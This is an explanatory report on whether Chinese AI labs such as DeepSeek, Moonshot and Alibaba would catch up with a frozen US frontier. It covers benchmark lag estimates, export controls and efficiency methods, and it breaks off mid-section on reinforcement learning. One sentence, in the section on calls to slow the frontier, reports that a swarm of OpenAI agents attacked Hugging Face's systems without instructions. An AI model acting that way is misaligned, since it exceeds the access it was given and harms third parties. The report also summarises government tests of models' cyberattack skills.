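# Would Chinese AI labs catch up if the frontier were frozen?

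## The follower labs and the idea of a frozen frontier

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of most capable models at a given date. In December 2026, US companies make these models, chiefly Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google. A group of Chinese companies is months behind them and has far less computing power. The Chinese companies are fast followers, which means they reproduce a leader's capabilities soon after the leader has shown them, and at lower cost.

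During 2026, people inside the leading US companies began to ask for slower progress at the frontier. Their proposals differ a good deal, but all of them raise the question of whether the Chinese labs would catch up if the leaders stopped or slowed down. If so, a pause might do China little harm, and Beijing might even welcome one. Washington could refuse a pause for the same reason.

### Three Chinese labs

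DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's release list for 2026 includes V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September. The Flash model has 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek released an update on 17 October, V4.1-Flash-1017, which it advertised as faster and less wordy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

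Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. Its flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that, in Alibaba's own charts, the model narrowly led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test and clearly trailed it on another.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that an improved version, K3.1 Pro, took fourth place in October on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's president said in January that the company used 1 percent of the resources of the top US labs, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. Nobody has audited this boast,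 but it is typical of how the followers present themselves.

### Open weights

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, also called weights, until the model predicts and answers well. A developer can keep the finished weights on its own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the model is usually called "open-weight", and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and train it further.

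A follower cannot download the US frontier models, so it has to rebuild their capabilities from whatever it can learn or collect from outside. But the Chinese labs have published many of their own best models, so each can study what the others built. Sizov (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described Qwen as the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world.

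This openness has begun to narrow for the strongest models. Alibaba released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but withheld those of Qwen4-Max. In early December it published a much smaller relative, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports. Moonshot still promised open weights for both K3 and K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek has chosen a middle course with a risk framework dated December 2026, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises. The company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It may publish a model that falls below the strongest open-weight model, but one that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the top tier,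 which covers models at the global frontier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin. If DeepSeek caught up with a frozen frontier in one of these areas, its policy would therefore make it more reluctant to publish the model.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

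training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Take an invented model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. The product is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 475 years for the job, and 1,900 such chips would need about three months. The number of chips that a developer can obtain therefore sets a limit on how large a model it can train in a reasonable time, and on how many experiments it can run beforehand.

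The word "active" matters because the large Chinese models are mixtures of experts. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them for each token. The Kimi team says K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Its total of 2.8 trillion parameters is therefore a poor guide to what it cost to train.

The rule of thumb also counts only the FLOP of the main phase, so it misses improvements from post-training, in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. These improvements can be large. According to Franzen, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, and in about three months its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 44 to 55.

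In the 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats training compute as the main determinant of a model's quality and equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Better methods can in principle produce more capability from the same compute (algorithmic efficiency), but Alexander argues that they spread so quickly between the United States and China that neither keeps an edge for long. The figures are rough and a year old, but the argument is still useful because it separates methods, which spread easily, from chips, which do not.

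### Export controls

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The US controls that matter most here cover advanced AI chips, many of them designed by Nvidia, and the equipment used to make such chips. Alexander writes that few restrictions applied to China until about 2023, when the US cut exports sharply. In 2025 the well-known Chinese models still depended mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the controls and some smuggled through third countries, especially Singapore and Malaysia. Alexander expected China's own chip production to take a decade or more to make up the loss.

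Chinese companies are trying to shorten that wait. According to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), Alibaba told investors in November 2026 that it was training its next generation of Qwen on chips it had designed itself, and its chief executive announced two more chips for mass production in 2027. The announcement is evidence that Chinese chips can handle a serious training run, but not that Alibaba has enough of them or that they match Nvidia's in speed or cost.

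Export controls restrict hardware, but they do not stop Chinese engineers from reading research papers, and they do little to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower lab under these controls can therefore be short of compute and still have access to plenty of ideas.

### Who has asked for a slower frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatures, some from chief executives and chief scientists; the count later passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz's sympathetic commentary, *Frontier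 Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later use and did not call for a change of pace now. They turned to governments because any company or country that slows down alone expects the others to pass it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei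 wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In November Amodei turned this into an outline for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the elements: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing with a government power to block unsafe training or release, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a brake on the pace of the whole industry. The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei has in mind 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days and postponed the training of its next model from November to January (Parekh, 2026). Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

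Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but others were suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead at the time and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Officials in Beijing could raise the same objection to any American proposal that kept the competitors in their current order.

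The most far-reaching plan is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario from the forecasting group, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and humanity delays superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every way) until 2040. The plan would make all AI research public and deliberately let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

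### Four kinds of limit

Words like "pause", "freeze" and "slowdown" cover rules with very different effects on a follower. Four kinds of limit need separate names:

- A *compute cap* is a rule that no training run may use more than a set number of FLOP.
- A *capability ceiling* is a rule that no one may build a model more capable than a set level, while developers below that level may climb to it.
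- A *standstill* is a rule that every developer stops improving its models where it is, which leaves the gap between them as it was.
- A *one-sided halt* is a situation in which the United States stops or slows and China does not.

The proposals of 2026 do not fit neatly into these categories. Plan A is closest to a capability ceiling, though its ceiling would rise slowly over the years. Amodei's legislation alone would be a mild one-sided halt, because Congress can bind American companies but has little power over Chinese ones. Only the third step of the September plan would include China. The employees' letter is compatible with all four categories.

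Because of government action in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Such measures restrict access to models that already exist. They affect what customers can use and what a follower can observe and copy, but they don't change the frontier if the term includes unreleased models.

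### The claim

The argument that China would lose little from a pause starts from the claim that Chinese labs lag because the frontier keeps moving. By the time they match the leaders' models, the leaders have built better ones. A pause would stop the frontier from moving, so the Chinese labs would catch up. China would then have models as good as anyone's, so it would lose little and have good reason to agree.

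The simplest estimate of the catch-up time assumes that the follower keeps its old speed after the leader stops. Let C(t) be the capability of the leader's best model at time t, and let L be the calendar lag, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower's capability at time t is then C(t − L). If the leader stops at time T, the frontier stays at C(T), and a follower that continues along the leader's old path at the old speed gets there at T + L. The catch-up time therefore equals the calendar lag. With a lag of eight months and a freeze on 1 January, for example, the two sides would reach parity (equally capable best models) on 1 September. But the follower's old speed was measured while the leader was still advancing, and it might not last after a freeze.

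Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both use some form of the argument that follower labs would catch up. Under Plan A, catching up is part of what the deal offers countries behind the leader. Critics of American regulation see it as the danger, and Amodei felt he had to answer them in November, when he called for tighter controls on chips and distillation alongside the new rules.

Each step of the argument leaves a question open. Chinese labs may lag because the frontier keeps advancing or because they have fewer chips, and a chip shortage would outlast any freeze. It is also unclear which of the four limits would stop the frontier, since methods can improve under a compute cap and companies can hold stronger models than they release. Once the leaders had no new advances to copy, the followers might keep their speed, or they might depend so much on copying that they would slow down before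 reaching the top. Two further questions are how much parity would help China if the United States could still run many more copies of an equally good model, and whether Washington would sign an agreement that gave up its lead.

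## How far behind the Chinese models are

If a follower kept its old speed after a freeze, its catch-up time would equal its calendar lag, so it matters whether that lag is two months or eight. Press coverage in 2026 was contradictory. In spring, after a US government test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the Chinese labs were losing ground. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* drew the opposite conclusion from user votes and a test of front-end coding (programming the visible part of a website). Both articles relied on real measurements, but of different tasks and in different units.

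### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. It tends to be too hard for almost every model when it is new and too easy a year or two later, so no single benchmark can track AI progress for long. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

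score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In the 1 September 2026 data that Epoch used to study how fast the frontier is moving, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, has 157.3.

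### From points to months

Epoch AI uses the scores to calculate a lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date when the leading US model's score was the same or lower. The time since that date is the calendar lag. Scores less than one point apart count as equal.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was 4.4 months behind the US frontier when it was announced on 16 July 2026. US models first passed K3's score on 5 March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead with 158.6 points, more than a point above K3. The previous US leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had led since 5 February with 156.2 points, which is below K3's score.

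Epoch found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

This kind of lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Epoch's data to 1 September contain no Chinese model better than K3, so by that date the lag had risen from 4.4 to 5.9 months, although no US lab had raised the frontier in the meantime. Chinese labs therefore look closer to the frontier on the day they launch a better model than on the day before.

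The scores are also estimates, and Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. K3's lag on launch day would have been a little over five months if its true score were at the bottom of that range, and just under three months if it were at the top. A one-month difference between two published lags therefore means very little.

### How eight points became four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a second comparison, between open-weight and closed models. It is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States because most of the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the US frontier models were closed. Between 1 January and 28 May, the best open models were on average four months and 8 points behind.

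These two numbers do not seem to fit together. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. At that speed the deficit comes to

8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 ≈ 7 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from a lenient rule. To measure uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, so an open model that was probably still worse could pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

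The rest of the difference arises because the frontier rises in steps, while the conversion assumes it rises steadily. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the frontier from 158.6 to 161.7 points. The best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K2.6, had 151.0, so its deficit grew from 7.6 to 10.7 points, or from about six and a half months to nine at the frontier's average speed. Its calendar lag of about five months grew by only one day, because that lag is counted from the previous November, when US models passed K2.6's level.

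For a freeze, the point gap is more useful than the calendar lag because a follower would have to close the whole gap to catch up. The point gap includes all the leader's progress up to today, while the calendar lag doesn't measure how far the leader has advanced since it was at the follower's level.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in points when the frontier moves faster. Models without reasoning had raised the frontier by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a deficit of 8 points would have meant a lag of 16 months. The 14-month lag behind GPT-4 therefore can't be compared directly with the lags of 2026.

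### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models itself instead of collecting published scores. In April 2026 it tested the first version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which DeepSeek updated in August. CAISI (2026) concluded that this version was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI uses a statistical method similar to Epoch's but applies it to individual tasks. It estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. V4 Pro scored 800 points on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

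DeepSeek's own report had put V4 Pro near Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. On nine tests, CAISI found large differences between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro in some fields and hardly any in others:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
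| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls, so a Chinese reader might distrust its verdict. But it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a technical fault. Epoch's figures also support the comparison with GPT-5, since V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. The eight-month estimate is fair for V4 Pro, but it probably overstates the lag of China as a whole, because Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost two points higher on the ECI.

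By early summer the result was a little better for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed Kimi K3 on cyber skills alone. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models did so six or seven times. The second test required working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 did not achieve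 the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

The two institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on that second test. They did not estimate the lag in months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at a US think tank, put it at about six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) and estimated that China was staying six to eight months behind overall.

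### Gaps of 3 percent

Other well-known figures make the lead look negligible. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 says the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the best US model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 percent.

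These ratings come from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. As in chess, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. Here it is about 40 points, and under the usual formula the expected share of votes for the leader is

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 percent

The 2.7 percent gap between the US and Chinese models' Arena ratings depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but users would still prefer the US model 56 percent of the time. The votes show that many users barely notice which country's model has answered their everyday questions.

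Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a collection of tests scored from 0 to 100. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was 15 percent early in 2026, about 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

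Near the top of such a scale, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. In CAISI's model, the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that on a task V4 Pro solves half of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate is 43 percentage points higher. On a task V4 Pro solves 97 percent of the time, the same gap adds less than three percentage points, because GPT-5.5 cannot score above 100 percent. Models that are far apart on hard tasks will therefore score nearly the same on a test made up mostly of easy ones.

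Even on the ECI, which has no ceiling, the gap is small in percentage terms. Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 by 5 points out of 162, or about 3 percent. But the US frontier advanced by only about 8 percent of the score from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, so a 3 percent gap is equivalent to a lag of four or five months.

### Training for the test

Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily a lab can do this by building many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's and training its model on them. The model's score then rises faster than the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

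US labs can also optimise for public tests, so this distorts the measured lag only if Chinese labs do it more. There are signs that they do. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and says heavier optimisation for public tests is a plausible reason. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but on the non-public PortBench it scored 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

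PortBench is only one test, though, and nobody outside CAISI can inspect it. Its tasks may be harder or longer than those in the public tests, so a Chinese model could do badly on it even if it hadn't been trained for the public tests.

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the combined score of four recent benchmarks they chose for long tasks such as programming and online research. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because the software Anthropic has built around it is better and partly because they don't think benchmarks perfectly substitute for real tasks.

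### Tasks on which the lag is longer

The measured lag can vary severalfold depending on the choice of tasks. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about one and a half months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of the ECI. Programming and the use of software tools, the areas where Chinese labs have advanced most, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. For a company that wants a cheap programming assistant, the shorter lag may well be more relevant.

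Moonshot's own comparison was narrower still. On its 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work with tools, and none covered very long texts, cyberattacks, biology or advanced mathematics. In Epoch's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

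Chinese experts describe much the same weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. The effect of a capability ceiling would therefore depend on which skill it limited. Chinese labs would have little catching up to do if the ceiling were on programming skill, but a good deal if it were on cyberattack skills.

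### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons leave out some of the strongest US models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, had a limited release on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had been using a version of it since 24 February. He estimates its ECI at about 161.

Including Anthropic's then-unreleased model from February would hardly change K3's calendar lag. The US frontier would have passed K3's level on 24 February instead of 5 March, nine days earlier. The effect on the point gap is larger. At the end of February the best public US model scored 156.2, and Anthropic's unreleased model was nearly 5 points ahead of it, or about four months of progress at the usual speed. If a freeze let companies keep such models, the followers would have more to catch up on than the public scores suggest.

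OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a 114-day delay between Mythos and the public Fable 5, assuming Mythos was ready in mid-February. Chinese labs also need time before a launch, so only the difference between the two sides' delays adds to the true lag. In scaling01's view, more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of that difference.

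### Is the lag shrinking?

Percentage gaps have moved in both directions. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell steeply during 2026, reaching 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's estimate rose from 0.4 percent in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was close behind OpenAI's o1, to 2.7 percent in March 2026. Converting either series into months requires knowing how fast the frontier moved on the same test.

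Epoch's scores of 1 September allow a more consistent comparison. Six Chinese models took the national lead between January and August 2026. With Epoch's one-point rule, their positions on their release dates were:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Points behind the US leader | Calendar lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
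| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The lag in time hardly changed. The gap in points narrowed with K3, but one model is weak evidence of a trend, and the US companies released nothing above Fable 5's score between early June and mid-August. scaling01 suspects they were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty. The trend lines he fitted in July never cross on the ECI, but on the Artificial Analysis index the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027.

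Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by the followers' speed. They divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). They conclude that the time halves with every era. Three eras are a small sample, however, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, another early model of the agent era. Both agent-era figures are close to the lags in the table.

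The evidence is patchier for the autumn because V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and newer US models all came out after Epoch's data end. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily in October that the gap was two to three months. That is plausible for programming and everyday use, but on broader measures the lag has been fairly stable in 2026, at roughly four to eight months depending on the test and the day. On some measures it is shorter than the average since 2023, but it is not declining steadily towards zero. Some observers now expect it to grow because of tighter chip rules, and Ahmed (2026) gives nine months as the upper end in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

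## Algorithmic efficiency, invented and copied

Chinese labs have stayed within four to eight months of the frontier with far fewer chips than the US leaders, partly because they get more out of each chip. Some of their methods raise algorithmic efficiency, and others make a chip perform more operations per second. Chinese engineers invented some of these methods and copied others from American companies and universities. Whether a method was invented or copied matters for a freeze, because a follower can copy only what someone else has already worked out.

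### Mixtures of experts and the cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, made Chinese efficiency famous. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. In most of its layers, a small component called the router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that processes every token. Only 37 billion parameters do any work on a given token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the main phase of training took

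6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, the count would have been 18 times as high:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The factor of 18 overstates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters on every token would also perform better. A fairer comparison is between a mixture of experts and an ordinary ("dense") model of equal ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, a ratio of about 27 to 1. According to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*, it performed about as well as dense models with 32 billion parameters on less than a tenth of the training compute. That saving is closer to tenfold than 27-fold, and other changes to the design may have contributed to it.

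Google researchers had been building language models with mixtures of experts since 2017. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the experts smaller and more numerous and to spread the work among them. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The more recent Chinese flagships use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token than V3 does. The figures for the two Kimi models come from Moonshot's technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026), those for V4-Pro from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Qwen4-Max from *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026).

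| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |

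Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less compute than DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. DeepSeek has therefore used its efficiency gains to build a more capable model, and its training compute has kept growing.

### A smaller memory for attention

A language model writes one token at a time. Its attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones to determine which of them matter. The model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of the chips' memory. The number of comparisons grows faster, and a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

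DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache. Each attention layer in V3 has 128 heads, which work in parallel and pick up different connections in the text. With ordinary attention, every head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which makes

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

per token and layer. MLA stores a single compressed list of 576 numbers, from which the model recovers what each head needs. The cache is 57 times smaller.

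DeepSeek's later models also reduce the number of comparisons, which MLA does not. In some layers of V4, the model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. A scoring step that takes little compute then picks out the few merged entries likely to matter, and the attention mechanism ignores the rest. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry but use all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a text length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the FLOP per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs.

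Moonshot and Alibaba use another method in many of their layers, replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the model updates after every token. Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024, and Moonshot uses its own refinement of it, Kimi Delta Attention. A fixed-size memory loses detail in long texts, so both labs also include layers that can look up individual tokens. In K3, these layers use a variant of DeepSeek's MLA. In the Qwen4 design, they use a sparse attention that selects small blocks of text (LMSYS, 2026).

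Most of these savings come when the model is running, but running the model is now a large part of training too. A reasoning model improves by writing out many long solutions and receiving feedback on them, so attention that needs less compute lets a lab train on more solutions with the same chips.

### More operations from each chip

Developers used to train language models mainly with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips of that generation can multiply twice as fast. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so rounding errors can spoil a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

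Low precision lets a chip do the same number of operations in less time, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips can finish a larger training run. By 2026 DeepSeek and Moonshot were using only 4 bits for most of their models' weights, which allows just 16 possible values. They round the weights during post-training so that the model can adapt. On current chips, the mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers in DeepSeek's V4 is no faster than 8 bits throughout, and DeepSeek expects a gain of at most a third from future hardware. The immediate benefit is that the model needs less memory. At 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits.

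Chips also lose time waiting for data. A large mixture of experts spans many chips, and each token has to travel to the ones that hold its experts. This was a particular problem for DeepSeek because it trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links to comply with the first export controls. In V4, DeepSeek divides the experts into waves, so that the chips can work on one wave while the data for the next arrive. V4 ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with this method as with a strong conventional program, and up to 1.96 times as fast in settings such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and published the code for Nvidia's.

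AI now does some of this engineering. Kimi (2026) reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chips.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Deciding what counts as success is difficult, since a mediocre answer to a very hard question may deserve more credit than a good answer to an easy one. The standard method uses a second neural network, the value model, to predict how good an answer will be, and gives credit to answers that beat the prediction. The value model is often about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

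DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), published in 2024, does without it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average of their rewards takes the place of the prediction:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

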